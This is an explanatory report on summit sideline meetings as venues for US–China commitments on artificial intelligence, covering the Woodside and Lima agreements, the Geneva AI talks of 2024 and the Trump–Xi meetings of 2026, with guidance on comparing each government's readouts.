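# Summit sidelines as venues for US–China AI commitments

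## What is a meeting on the sidelines of a summit, and what counts as a commitment?

A sideline meeting is a bilateral meeting between two leaders who are both attending a larger multinational gathering, held at or near its venue. Xi Jinping met Joe Biden in person three times during Biden's presidency, and he has met Donald Trump four times since Trump returned to office in January 2025. Five of those seven meetings took place on the sidelines of a summit. Two of the five, both with Biden, produced commitments on artificial intelligence (AI). In Woodside, California, in November 2023, the presidents launched government talks on AI, and in Lima, Peru, a year later, they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

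Neither promise was a treaty, and the presidents did not sign a text. To find out what the two governments promised, readers have to rely on the summaries each published afterwards, which do not always match.

### APEC and the G20

Four of the seven meetings happened because of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, or APEC. According to APEC's *What is Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation?*, the forum dates from 1989 and has 21 members. The United States was a founding member, and China joined in 1991 with Hong Kong and Taiwan (which takes part as "Chinese Taipei"). Members decide by consensus and take on no treaty obligations. A different member hosts each year, and the year ends with an Economic Leaders' Meeting. According to APEC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the forum issues a declaration at this meeting of its priorities for the year ahead.

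The Group of Twenty (G20) summit is the other regular occasion. The G20's members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. The countries account for around 85% of world output, according to CBS News' *Trump announces plans to host 2026 G20 summit at his Doral resort*. The summit also rotates among members. Indonesia hosted it in Bali in 2022, and the United States will host it on 14 and 15 December 2026 at Trump's golf resort in Doral, on the edge of Miami. WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026) gave those dates in late November.

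Both forums deal mainly with trade and growth, and the commitments from Woodside and Lima are not APEC documents. The forums provide a date, known long in advance, on which both presidents have their own reasons to be in the same area, so neither has to travel for the other's sake. Bilateral meetings are then routine. The Associated Press story in WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026) lists "scores of bilateral meetings on the sidelines" among the summit's usual traditions, along with the gala dinner and the group photo. A meeting "on the sidelines" can take place away from the summit venue. Biden and Xi met at the Filoli estate in Woodside, as Good Morning America (2023) reported, while APEC gathered in San Francisco, and Trump and Xi held their 2025 meeting at Busan's airport.

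### Who meets, on what occasion, and where

A state visit is a trip that one leader makes to the other's country solely for the bilateral relationship. Trump made one to China from 13 to 15 May 2026 (Fudan University, 2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) also calls Xi's trip to Washington in September a state visit. Ceremony does not reliably distinguish state visits from other trips. When Trump flew to Shenzhen for APEC in November, Xi greeted him at the airport, which he had done for no other foreign leader, and the welcome included both national anthems. The trip was still not a formal state visit, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* pointed out. Trump had come for APEC, and the newspaper reported that the bilateral meeting lasted an hour.

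Below the leaders, governments hold official talks, known as Track 1, in which participants speak for their governments. Unofficial dialogue, or Track 2, brings together scholars, former officials and company staff who cannot bind anyone. If serving officials join, it becomes Track 1.5. Either kind can be a dedicated dialogue, meaning a meeting on one subject only. The May 2024 meeting in Geneva between American and Chinese officials on AI was a dedicated Track 1 dialogue.

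The table lists the seven meetings and the one Washington expects in Miami. The occasions of the Trump–Xi meetings come from the list in Diario Las Américas' *Xi Jinping asistirá en diciembre a la Cumbre del G20 en Miami*.

| Meeting | Occasion | Host country | AI in a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bali, November 2022 | G20 | Indonesia | No AI commitment |
| Woodside, November 2023 | APEC | United States | Government talks on AI |
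| Lima, November 2024 | APEC | Peru | Human control over nuclear use |
| Busan, October 2025 | APEC | South Korea | Trade truce, no commitment on AI risk |
| Beijing, May 2026 | State visit | China | AI as a subject for bilateral dialogue |
| Washington, September 2026 | State visit | United States | A channel for AI incidents and a new AI dialogue |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | APEC | China | Trump announces "joint guardrails", no details |
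| Miami, expected December 2026 | G20 | United States | Still to come |

"The sidelines" refers to the occasion of a meeting, not its location, so a sideline meeting can also be on neutral ground, meaning in a third country. The meetings in Lima, Bali and Busan were both. The Woodside and Shenzhen meetings were also on the sidelines, but Woodside is in the United States and Shenzhen is in China.

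Meetings therefore differ in three ways: who meets, on what occasion, and where. Explaining why a meeting succeeded requires separating these variables. The Geneva meeting was a dedicated dialogue among officials, while the Lima meeting was between presidents on the margins of APEC, but both took place on neutral ground. If Lima produced a statement and Geneva did not, neutral ground cannot explain the difference.

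Some pairs of meetings allow a cleaner comparison. Woodside and Lima involved the same two presidents at the same annual summit a year apart, and differed mainly in place, with the first on US soil and the second in a third country. In Beijing and Shenzhen, the same two leaders met in the same country six months apart, first on a state visit and then at APEC, so the main difference was the occasion. These comparisons are not controlled tests, because there are only seven meetings in four years, and the agenda, the trade dispute and the technology all changed from one to the next.

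### Readouts and their legal standing

Two governments can end a meeting with a joint statement, a single text that both publish. The American and Chinese presidents have rarely issued one. They issued none after Woodside, for instance, and VOA had to compare each side's separate written statement. But a sideline meeting can produce a common text when the leaders want one. In Shenzhen, the Chinese, Russian and American leaders issued a three-way declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

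A sidelines meeting usually produces two readouts, which are accounts of the meeting that each government writes and publishes separately for its own public. *Tale of Two Readouts* (2024), a China-US Focus commentary on a Biden–Xi telephone call, described readouts as "nationalistic narrative summaries designed to play to the home team". On that view, each side heard what it wanted to hear and neither was lying. VOA noted that after Woodside, the Chinese readout recorded a promise by Biden in Bali not to support Taiwan's independence, which the White House left out. The gap was wider after the first day of talks in Beijing in May 2026. Semafor reported that the White House wrote about Chinese investment, the Strait of Hormuz and Iran's nuclear programme, none of which the Chinese side mentioned, while Beijing included a warning over Taiwan that Washington omitted.

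Officials' remarks to the press are weaker evidence than a readout. After Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a television interviewer that the presidents had agreed on a human role in military decisions involving AI, but the official Chinese news agency reported only a general statement from Xi about keeping AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both accounts.

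Readouts create no legal obligations. Under the State Department regulation *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (eCFR, 2023), an international agreement exists only if the parties intend to be legally bound. This excludes documents "intended to have political or moral weight," such as the Helsinki Final Act, the 1975 East–West accord, so a nonbinding document can still be important. Vague wording is usually also a sign that a text is not binding. The regulation gives the example of a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system." The affirmation of "the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) seems similarly vague.

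The United States told the UN's International Law Commission in 2025 that it reserves "shall" and "agree" for binding texts. In a government's own account of a summit, however, "agreed" does not necessarily signal a binding commitment. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), Trump and Xi "agreed" to build a constructive relationship. The word has its everyday sense there, because the fact sheet is one government's publication rather than an instrument between two.

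Such promises are easy to give because they have no legal force. As the US submission notes, a president can enter into a non-binding understanding without approval from Congress, and a successor can abandon it the same way. The readouts may also be the fullest text that exists. The Case-Zablocki Act, which governs the reporting of international agreements to Congress, requires the executive to put oral binding agreements in writing. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) finds no similar explicit requirement for oral non-binding ones. In most instances, the State Department also does not have to send Congress a text that merely records the general outcomes of a senior officials' meeting, provided the text becomes public within 30 days.

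A workable definition of a commitment is therefore a political one, covering any act, restraint or standing mechanism that both governments publicly say they have agreed to. The hardest condition to meet is that both governments say so, which is why the two summaries should be read side by side.

### How to compare two readouts

In an invented example, one government writes, "The two leaders agreed to open a hotline for AI accidents by March," and the other, "The President stressed that both sides should strengthen communication on AI safety."

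The two sentences differ in grammatical subject, verb and object. The first government reports a joint position, while the second reports only its own president's view. "Agreed" describes a decision, whereas "stressed" describes a wish. The first sentence specifies a hotline with a deadline, and the second mentions only communication in general. The only idea in both sentences is that more communication about AI safety would be good. The hotline is one government's claim, and there is no commitment to it. Had the second government written "The two sides will establish a hotline for AI accidents", there would be a commitment to the hotline, though not to the March deadline.

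Omitting an item from one readout does not amount to denying it, however. Graham Webster, who compared earlier American and Chinese outcome lists, judged that many of the gaps between them reflected differences in emphasis. He also doubted that the leaders had discussed every item on the long Chinese list in a short meeting. Listing an item may let Chinese officials signal that their top leaders still support work going on lower in the bureaucracy, which is useful to know but is not a new promise.

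Shared wording can also mislead, because each government may mean something different by it. After the Beijing visit, both governments used the phrase "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The Council on Foreign Relations observed that the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, took it to include respect for China's "core interests" and keeping competition within "proper limits". "Human control" of AI can likewise mean anything from control over a single nuclear decision to control over the technology as a whole.

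### Four tests of reliability

A reliable venue must at least produce a meeting. Summit dates rarely move, but leaders can stay away. The United States boycotted the G20 in Johannesburg in November 2025, according to Diario Las Américas' *Cumbre del G20 en Doral*. Xi's trip to Miami is not certain either. The State Department announced it on 12 November 2026 after a call between the two foreign ministers, but the Chinese account of the call did not confirm it, according to La Opinión's *EE.UU. anuncia visita de Xi Jinping para la cumbre del G20* (2026). The dates of state visits can slip. After Busan, Trump said he would go to China in April, according to Euro2day's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία ενός έτους συμφώνησαν Τραμπ-Σι*, but he went in May.

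The second test is whether both sides publish agreed text, either in a joint statement or as the same commitment in each side's readout.

Third, the promised action has to follow. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that a key measure of success would be whether the leaders' agreements turn into working arrangements. This is fairly easy to check for a standing mechanism such as a dialogue, which has to convene. The AI incident channel from the Washington visit was still unfinished in November. The Straits Times described an agreement in principle to explore a notification mechanism, with its scope and operation still unclear. A restraint such as the Lima statement is much harder to judge, because keeping it produces no visible action and outsiders cannot inspect how either government controls its nuclear weapons.

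A result can do poorly on the second test but better on the third. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) found that the Chinese wording on AI after Woodside was vaguer than the American wording, but officials from both countries met in Geneva six months later.

The last test is whether the result outlasts disputes and changes of government. Disputes are frequent enough to provide evidence. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips and Beijing threatened countermeasures, but the presidents still met. There is less evidence on changes of government, because Xi has led China throughout and Trump's return in January 2025 is the only change so far. Biden had two months left in office when he and Xi issued the Lima statement, and the Lowy Institute warned that Trump could abandon everything from that meeting and the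 earlier ones.

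## What did Biden and Xi agree on AI at Woodside in 2023?

At Woodside on 15 November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. They did not say what the talks would cover, who would take part or when they would begin. Press reports in the days before had raised hopes of a much larger agreement, including a ban on using AI in the control of nuclear weapons.

### The preparations

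The most regular preparatory talks were between Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's top diplomat. Relations were poor when they began. China had broken off military communications in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. A few months later, US forces shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon that had crossed the United States.

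Sullivan and Wang met in Vienna in May 2023, in Malta in September and in Washington in October. BusinessLIVE (2023) reported that the Malta talks took about 12 hours over two days. A US official said afterwards that Washington had told Beijing it was ready to work together on counternarcotics, AI and climate change. By October the two men were working towards a meeting of the presidents, according to the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2023). The APEC summit in San Francisco provided the occasion. Biden's aides had hoped for months to hold a meeting there, and Xi had skipped the G20 summit in India in September.

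Six days before the Woodside summit, US officials told reporters not to expect "a long list of outcomes or deliverables", according to the transcript in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2023). Asked whether fentanyl, AI and American detainees would come up, one official said only that it was "possible". The officials also named subjects on which the two governments had already begun working-level consultations, including arms control, maritime issues and debt, but did not mention AI among them.

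Both governments presented Woodside as more than a sideline meeting. A US official called it "more than just a bilat on the margins of a multilateral meeting". In *Wang Yi Speaks to the Press about the Summit Meeting* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Wang described it as a "standalone meeting" to which Biden had invited Xi. Woodside still fits the definition of a sideline meeting, since Xi made a single trip for the bilateral summit and the APEC leaders' meeting. By Wang's account, though, the meeting lasted four hours with simultaneous interpretation, and the day also included a lunch and a walk. APEC provided the occasion, but six months of preparation, which a state visit would also have needed, contributed to the result.

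### What each side wanted from a channel on AI

American aims are easier to establish than Chinese ones. Before the summit, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, said in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* that the White House wanted to limit the role of AI in nuclear command and control. This means the people, procedures and systems through which a state warns of an attack and orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, said in Semafor's *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* (2023) that he had heard US officials had approached China several times about talks on military AI and got "burned", because they thought the Chinese side was not engaging seriously.

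Accounts of Beijing's aims conflict. A Chinese embassy spokesman told Semafor that China wanted to cooperate with all parties on the risks of military AI. Tong Zhao, also of Carnegie, told Breaking Defense that China's diplomacy still centred on countering American efforts to set standards for AI, especially military AI. Bill Bishop, a journalist who writes a newsletter on China, reported that Beijing wanted an AI working group "to complain about tech controls".

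He meant the US export controls on advanced chips and the tools for making them, which the Biden administration had updated in the year before Woodside. Developers train large AI models on such chips, so American officials could hardly refuse to discuss the controls in a conversation about AI. Beijing could also present them as a test of sincerity, asking why it should cooperate on safety with a government that was trying to hold its industry back. The two governments did plan separate consultations on the subject, but Wang called it "export control", while the American readout has "export control enforcement". Under the American wording, officials would discuss only how Washington applied its controls. An AI channel would give Beijing another place to contest the policy itself.

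Xi's remarks at Woodside fit Bishop's report. He told Biden that export controls, investment screening and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests", according to *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quoted observers who welcomed the AI talks and also urged Washington to end its "reckless crackdown" on Chinese technology companies. This does not prove there was a plan, since Xi would probably have raised the controls anyway.

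It is also uncertain which government wanted the channel more. In Malta, American officials had named AI as a subject for cooperation, and Biden named it again in his opening remarks at Woodside, along with climate change and counternarcotics. Xi's opening remarks, transcribed in the White House's *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With President Xi Jinping of China* (2023), do not mention it. But Breaking Defense cited reports that China was seeking a wider dialogue on AI. Quite possibly both wanted talks, for different reasons. An agreement merely to talk suits that situation because the two sides don't have to settle the agenda first.

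### The nuclear pledge that did not appear

On the Saturday before the summit, the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, published an exclusive by Patrick, Magnier and Wang, *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*. It reported that the presidents were "poised to pledge a ban" on AI in autonomous weapons, such as drones, and in the control and deployment of nuclear warheads. The story relied on two unnamed sources.

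Neither readout contains any such pledge. The presidents did not set up formal discussions on nuclear command and control. Biden's aides said only that Sullivan would keep talking with Wang about it, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*. Semafor's more modest report on 14 November, that the two governments would probably set up a channel for AI talks, was close to what happened.

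Either the newspaper's sources overstated what the two governments were considering, or the governments tried for a pledge and failed. Breaking Defense gave reasons to suspect the sources had overstated it. It found no sign that either country would accept a binding limit on its freedom of action in AI, and it noted that a US president arguably cannot make such a commitment without Congress. Matt Murray, the senior US official for APEC, had also said before the summit that he did not expect an "agreement" on AI. The part about drones was especially hard to believe. Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution pointed out to Semafor that both countries had long had autonomous drones and were unlikely to give them up. The two countries also defined autonomous weapons differently. China tends to count a weapon as autonomous only if it operates without any human oversight and cannot be switched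 off, which excludes nearly everything a military might want to build.

These objections apply less to the nuclear part. Two presidents can make a political pledge without Congress, and Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, told Breaking Defense that human control over nuclear weapons looked like "the lowest-hanging fruit". But other governments had been hesitant. In February 2023 the United States had proposed a non-binding declaration on the military use of AI that included a passage on keeping humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. Two days before Woodside, Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins explained that the United States had removed the passage so that it would not become a "stumbling block" for countries willing to endorse the rest.

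Lawfare took the other view, that the United States had sought an agreement on nuclear command and control, or at least a formal dialogue, and had aimed too high. The two countries had held few direct conversations about military AI. The United States had already promised, in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions, so it would have given up nothing new by promising the same to China. Lawfare suggested that Chinese officials may have valued the idea less because an adversary proposed it, a bias psychologists call reactive devaluation.

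Outsiders cannot check how Chinese officials weighed the proposal, but later events suggest that neither the lack of a new American concession nor reactive devaluation was decisive. A year later in Lima, the two presidents affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, even though Washington was still China's rival and still had its own policy of human control. Sullivan called it the first such statement by the two countries in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The shortage of earlier talks is a better explanation, though China did not agree quickly. The Washington Times (2024) reported that in June 2024 a White House official said Beijing still did not accept the American position.

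### What the two readouts have in common

The American readout has a one-sentence paragraph on AI, in which the presidents "affirmed the need" to deal with the risks that advanced AI poses, and to make the technology safer, by means of "government talks" between the two countries. In the Chinese readout, the presidents "agreed to promote and strengthen dialogue and cooperation" in various areas, "including China-U.S. government talks on AI" and a working group on counternarcotics.

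The American and Chinese sentences share only the phrase "government talks", and that is all the two sides committed to. The Chinese wording is vaguer about the purpose of the talks, as Huang, Kardon and Sheehan noted in *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (2023), since only the American sentence mentions risk and safety. But it is firmer about whether talks would happen, because it uses "agreed" where the American text only "affirmed the need". Wang was clearer still when he told the press that the presidents had "agreed to establish government talks on artificial intelligence".

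The Chinese readout mentions AI four times, always as a field for cooperation. It places AI beside climate change and beside science and technology, and it paraphrases Biden as ready to "strengthen cooperation" with China on climate, drugs and AI. Wang listed the AI talks with climate under "global governance" rather than under military and security matters. When he spoke of risk, he meant American attempts to curb China's economy and technology, which he called "the biggest risk". American officials could therefore go into the talks expecting to discuss dangerous AI systems while Chinese officials expected to discuss cooperation and the barriers to it.

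Most practical details were missing. Neither text mentions military uses of AI, leaving it unclear whether the talks would cover them. "Government talks" could mean ministers or junior officials, and Biden added to the ambiguity at his news conference by saying "we're going to get our experts together". Neither government gave a date or named an agency to lead its side. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), the official news agency's announcement, has two sentences, which report the agreement and where the presidents reached it. After Sarah Beran of the National Security Council briefed reporters in the region, Breaking Defense's *Still ways to go before mil-to-mil talks with China restart* (2023) concluded that the presidents had agreed to little more than "the start of discussions" on AI and military contacts.

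### A small part of the package

Wang counted more than 20 deliverables from Woodside, including the AI talks. The governments had completed some of these deliverables before the presidents met. The table compares the AI talks with three others that appear in both readouts.

| Subject | What both governments announced | Detail in the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal drugs | A working group on counternarcotics | American text adds law enforcement coordination |
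| Military contacts | High-level communication resumes | Two sets of talks named, plus telephone calls between theatre commanders |
| Passenger flights | Work towards a significant increase | "Early next year" |
| AI | Government talks | None |

Biden gave AI a similarly small share of his opening statement at the news conference. He spent about 80 seconds on drugs, under 40 on military contacts and 23 on AI, according to the time stamps in Roll Call's *Press Conference* (2023). Yukon Huang, Sheehan's co-author, judged that the main successes from the White House's perspective were China's commitment to curb trade in fentanyl ingredients and the return of military dialogue.

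The two governments had no AI dialogue to resume, which can explain why the presidents agreed on so little detail. Officials would have had to design one from scratch. By contrast, the military channels had existed before 2022, as Isaac Kardon, the third co-author, pointed out, so the presidents could restart them by name. The two countries had also cooperated against drugs before. The lack of detail on AI is weak evidence that either president was insincere, but it left all the design work to officials.

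### Sheehan's advice on using the talks

Sheehan called the agreement on AI a "modest deliverable." One of his two recommendations to Washington was to find out which part of the Chinese state would be in charge. The Cyberspace Administration of China had written most of the country's AI rules and was the lead author of its Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced in October. But the Ministry of Science and Technology had led the Chinese delegation to Britain's AI Safety Summit at the start of November. The two bodies differ in their expertise and concerns, and China's leaders had sent mixed messages about which would represent the country abroad.

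This is sensible, but its use is limited because Beijing chooses the lead agency and Washington can only find out which one it is. Which agency attends may also matter less than its instructions. If Bishop was right that Beijing wanted to use the channel to complain about export controls, a delegation from either agency could have come with the same instructions.

Sheehan also advised Washington to put sharing practices with China ahead of formal, binding agreements. He argued that each country's own regulations would do more for AI safety than any treaty. Biden had signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, China was issuing rules and technical standards, and these were the "hard constraints" on how companies in each country built their models. He wanted officials to learn how the other side's constraints worked and compare methods for deploying AI safely. The failed nuclear pledge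 supports his advice, since Lawfare also concluded that the two governments needed many more conversations before they could agree on anything ambitious.

Some Americans objected to any cooperation with China on AI. Critics quoted by The Washington Times (2023) warned that the Chinese government could not be trusted. An exchange of practice is open to that objection because each side has to describe its methods and cannot easily check the other's account. Such an exchange also has no obvious end point. Without a text to negotiate, a delegation can spend the time airing grievances and still claim to have taken part, much as US diplomats thought had happened in earlier contacts on military AI.

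Sheehan's argument needs domestic rules to be more durable than they proved to be. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Such rules also apply mainly to civilian products. They do little to govern how armed forces use AI, and Washington would not learn from them who or what controls a Chinese nuclear launch. Even a non-binding statement by the two presidents can address that subject in a way that an exchange of regulatory methods cannot. Sheehan had told Semafor before the summit that a nuclear pledge would be significant. His advice to start with practice therefore works best for the safety of commercial AI systems, which is also the subject closest to the American sentence in the readout.

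## Why did the Geneva talks of May 2024 yield no agreement?

The presidents had left the details to officials, who took six months to arrange the talks promised at Woodside. American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss only AI. They reached no agreement, but neither government had planned for one. Their failure to hold a second session was more serious.

### What each side planned to discuss

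Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, and Wang Yi agreed in Beijing in April 2024 to hold the talks, according to BusinessLIVE's *US, China to discuss AI risks* (2024). An American official told reporters that the talks would focus on "risk and safety", especially in advanced systems, and would not aim at "any particular deliverables", according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). Han (2024), in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*, reported that the two sides would compare their definitions of "risk" and "safety", and that officials expected no joint statement.

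It made sense to start by comparing definitions, because early Chinese AI regulation had focused on political control of the systems' output, while the American delegation wanted to discuss what the most advanced systems might do.

The Americans also ruled out some subjects. A senior official said the talks would not promote technical collaboration and that US "technology protection policies", which included export controls on chips, were "not up for negotiation", according to CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. The official complained that China's rapid adoption of AI often undermined the security of the United States and its allies, and said the talks would let US officials raise this directly.

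China's foreign ministry announced a looser agenda. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), the two sides had agreed to discuss technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". The last phrase allowed the Chinese delegation to raise export controls, which the Americans had already said they would not negotiate, so the two sides were set to disagree before the talks began.

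### The delegations and their statements

Two officials led the American side: Tarun Chhabra, the White House's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. They brought colleagues from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists six bodies on the Chinese side:

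- the Ministry of Foreign Affairs
- the Communist Party's Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, which Wang directed
- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the Cyberspace Administration of China
- the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology

Neither the White House nor the English version of the Chinese statement named any of the Chinese officials. Sheehan had wondered after the Woodside summit whether the Cyberspace Administration or the Ministry of Science and Technology would represent China. Beijing sent officials from both, along with diplomats.

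The talks took place on a single day. Neither government said how many hours they lasted, and Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, calls them only "an extended session". The governments published separate statements the next day. The Chinese one appears in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

| Subject | American statement | Chinese statement |
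|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
| Risk | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | The risks of AI and measures to govern them |
| Benefits | AI for sustainable development, provided systems are safe | AI's contribution to social and economic development |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | US "restrictions and repression" |
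| International rules | A global consensus on safe and trustworthy AI | The United Nations as the main channel |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

Both statements report that officials exchanged views on the risks of AI, but they have little else of substance in common. Neither gives a date for another meeting. They also don't mention nuclear weapons, although the State Department had been pressing China and Russia to match American declarations that only humans would decide on nuclear use. When a reporter asked before the meeting whether that subject would have priority, the American official said only that he expected to discuss "the full range of risks".

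### What participants said afterwards

The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) gave a fuller account, based on four people who had attended. They described a large American delegation that soon lost its high hopes. The Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. In a similar 2024 account from China-US Focus, the Chinese representatives tried to reverse the tightening of US limits on technology transfer.

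In an NPR interview transcribed in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), Center said the purpose in Geneva was to "try and frame an agenda". He found the Chinese officials professional and courteous, but thought they had "decided to play for geopolitical advantage" and chosen not to take the risks seriously.

Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, attributed the lack of agreement to the people each government sent. Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, described the same mismatch and said it pulled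 the discussion towards politics and trade. They also wrote that the meeting focused on military AI, which matches neither government's stated agenda.

The official list of agencies complicates Singer's contrast. Four of the six Chinese bodies dealt with technology or the economy at home, and one of the two American leaders was a State Department envoy. The list isn't conclusive, since a science ministry can send staff who handle its foreign relations, but it suggests that Beijing had access to technical knowledge and made little use of it in Geneva.

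The evidence also leans toward the American side. Center and Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, are both American, and the Los Angeles Times did not say which delegation its four unnamed sources belonged to. A Chinese participant could fairly say that the Americans came to discuss dangers from advanced systems, most of them American, and refused to negotiate over the policy that most concerned China. The Americans had also come with a complaint about Chinese misuse. Center's claim that only his side took the mandate seriously therefore deserves some skepticism, though the Chinese statement confirms that export controls were a main concern for Beijing.

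### The case against trading chips for safety

The two sides might have bridged the gap with a bargain that Singer calls "chips for safety". The United States would have eased its controls on advanced AI chips in return for China's promise of stronger safety measures. Singer argues that Washington should refuse any such deal in 2026, as it did in 2024.

He proposes a narrow conversation about extreme risks, arguing that both countries have their own reasons to prevent them. People can misuse a model from San Francisco or Shenzhen to cause harm anywhere. He would start with methods for testing models, such as how to organise a "red team", a group that deliberately tries to make a model misbehave. Each side would hold back some details, including the prompts it uses to try to extract sensitive data. MacCarthy and Schonander also reject a trade and adopt Sheehan's idea of "parallel" action,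 in which neither government makes its own precautions conditional on a concession from the other.

A trade would have practical weaknesses too. Washington could not easily recover chips once Chinese companies had installed them, and it would struggle to check what it had received in exchange. Sullivan points out that counting missiles and warheads is far easier than counting algorithms, let alone determining everything an algorithm can do. Offering chips in exchange for safety measures might also encourage Beijing to withhold precautions it would otherwise take for its own benefit.

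The argument for a trade is that a shared interest only helps if both sides believe in it. If Chinese officials in 2024 thought runaway AI was a theoretical problem, the common danger gave them little reason to engage, and they wanted relief from export controls. Singer's alternative depends on his judgement that China now takes the risks more seriously.

A week after Geneva, Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, wrote that governments could not fully separate talks on AI from the rest of the relationship. Suspicion of US motives persisted. Before the talks planned for 2026, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technology, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). Washington's refusal to trade chips for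 promises still looks sound, because it could not have verified the promises. But the refusal left the American delegation in Geneva with little to offer that the Chinese side wanted.

### Did the meeting set a precedent?

Some assessments were more favorable. Sullivan conceded that the Geneva session produced no significant results, but he called holding it "an important step" and said both sides had identified critical areas of risk that needed more work. Harjani thought that the two governments had set low expectations and that meeting at all was a good sign when relations were so tense. He saw the talks as a precedent for later ones that could improve understanding and reduce the danger of miscommunication.

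Strictly speaking, Geneva also fulfilled the promise from Woodside, which was only to hold talks.

Sullivan's claim about areas of risk is hard to assess, because neither government published a list of them and because he had a stake in the outcome as Biden's adviser. Harjani's judgement was reasonable in May 2024, but a precedent is useful only if someone follows it, and nobody did for two years. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the presidents agreed in May 2026 to start a new government dialogue on AI. This was a return to the Geneva format. The first meeting had provided a model and some warnings about what to avoid, but not a working channel.

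### The second round that never took place

Sullivan and Wang met in Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024 and agreed to hold another session of the AI dialogue "at an appropriate time", according to Xinhua (2024). The Phnom Penh Post's *US, China agree to expand military talks, continue AI cooperation* attributed this announcement to Beijing, but reported that both sides had agreed to the planned call between military commanders. No second round had followed by May 2026, when Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* described the Geneva meeting as the only one so far.

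The exact reason is unclear, but the lack of a date is probably part of it. By late August, the US presidential election was ten weeks away and Biden was not a candidate, so Chinese officials had good reason to wait and see who would govern next. They would also have seen little harm in waiting. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Xi and Wang regarded cooperation on AI as "a longer-term process that would play out over time".

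After the election, Sullivan advised Trump's incoming team to pick up the dialogue. He said the new administration's view was "far more laissez-faire" and that it did not seem particularly interested. Harjani had warned in May 2024 that a Trump administration might suspend the talks, but there was no scheduled meeting to suspend, and the channel lapsed because neither government arranged one.

American interest returned in the spring of 2026, after the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in both Washington and Beijing had prompted discussions about an emergency channel.

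### Place, delegations or urgency?

Little suggests that Geneva was the wrong place to meet. None of the participants blamed the location, and Lima, where the two countries did reach a commitment, was also neutral ground. Sullivan and Wang met in Beijing in August and planned another session, but it never took place. Unlike an annual summit, the Geneva talks had no fixed date for the next meeting, but a dedicated dialogue in Washington would have lacked one too.

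The delegations are a more plausible cause, though their make-up probably mattered more than their rank. Harjani called the participants mid-level officials, while *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*, an Associated Press story published by PBS, called them high-level envoys. Either way, they lacked the authority to rewrite export controls. More senior Americans could have had that authority, but Washington had already decided against using it.

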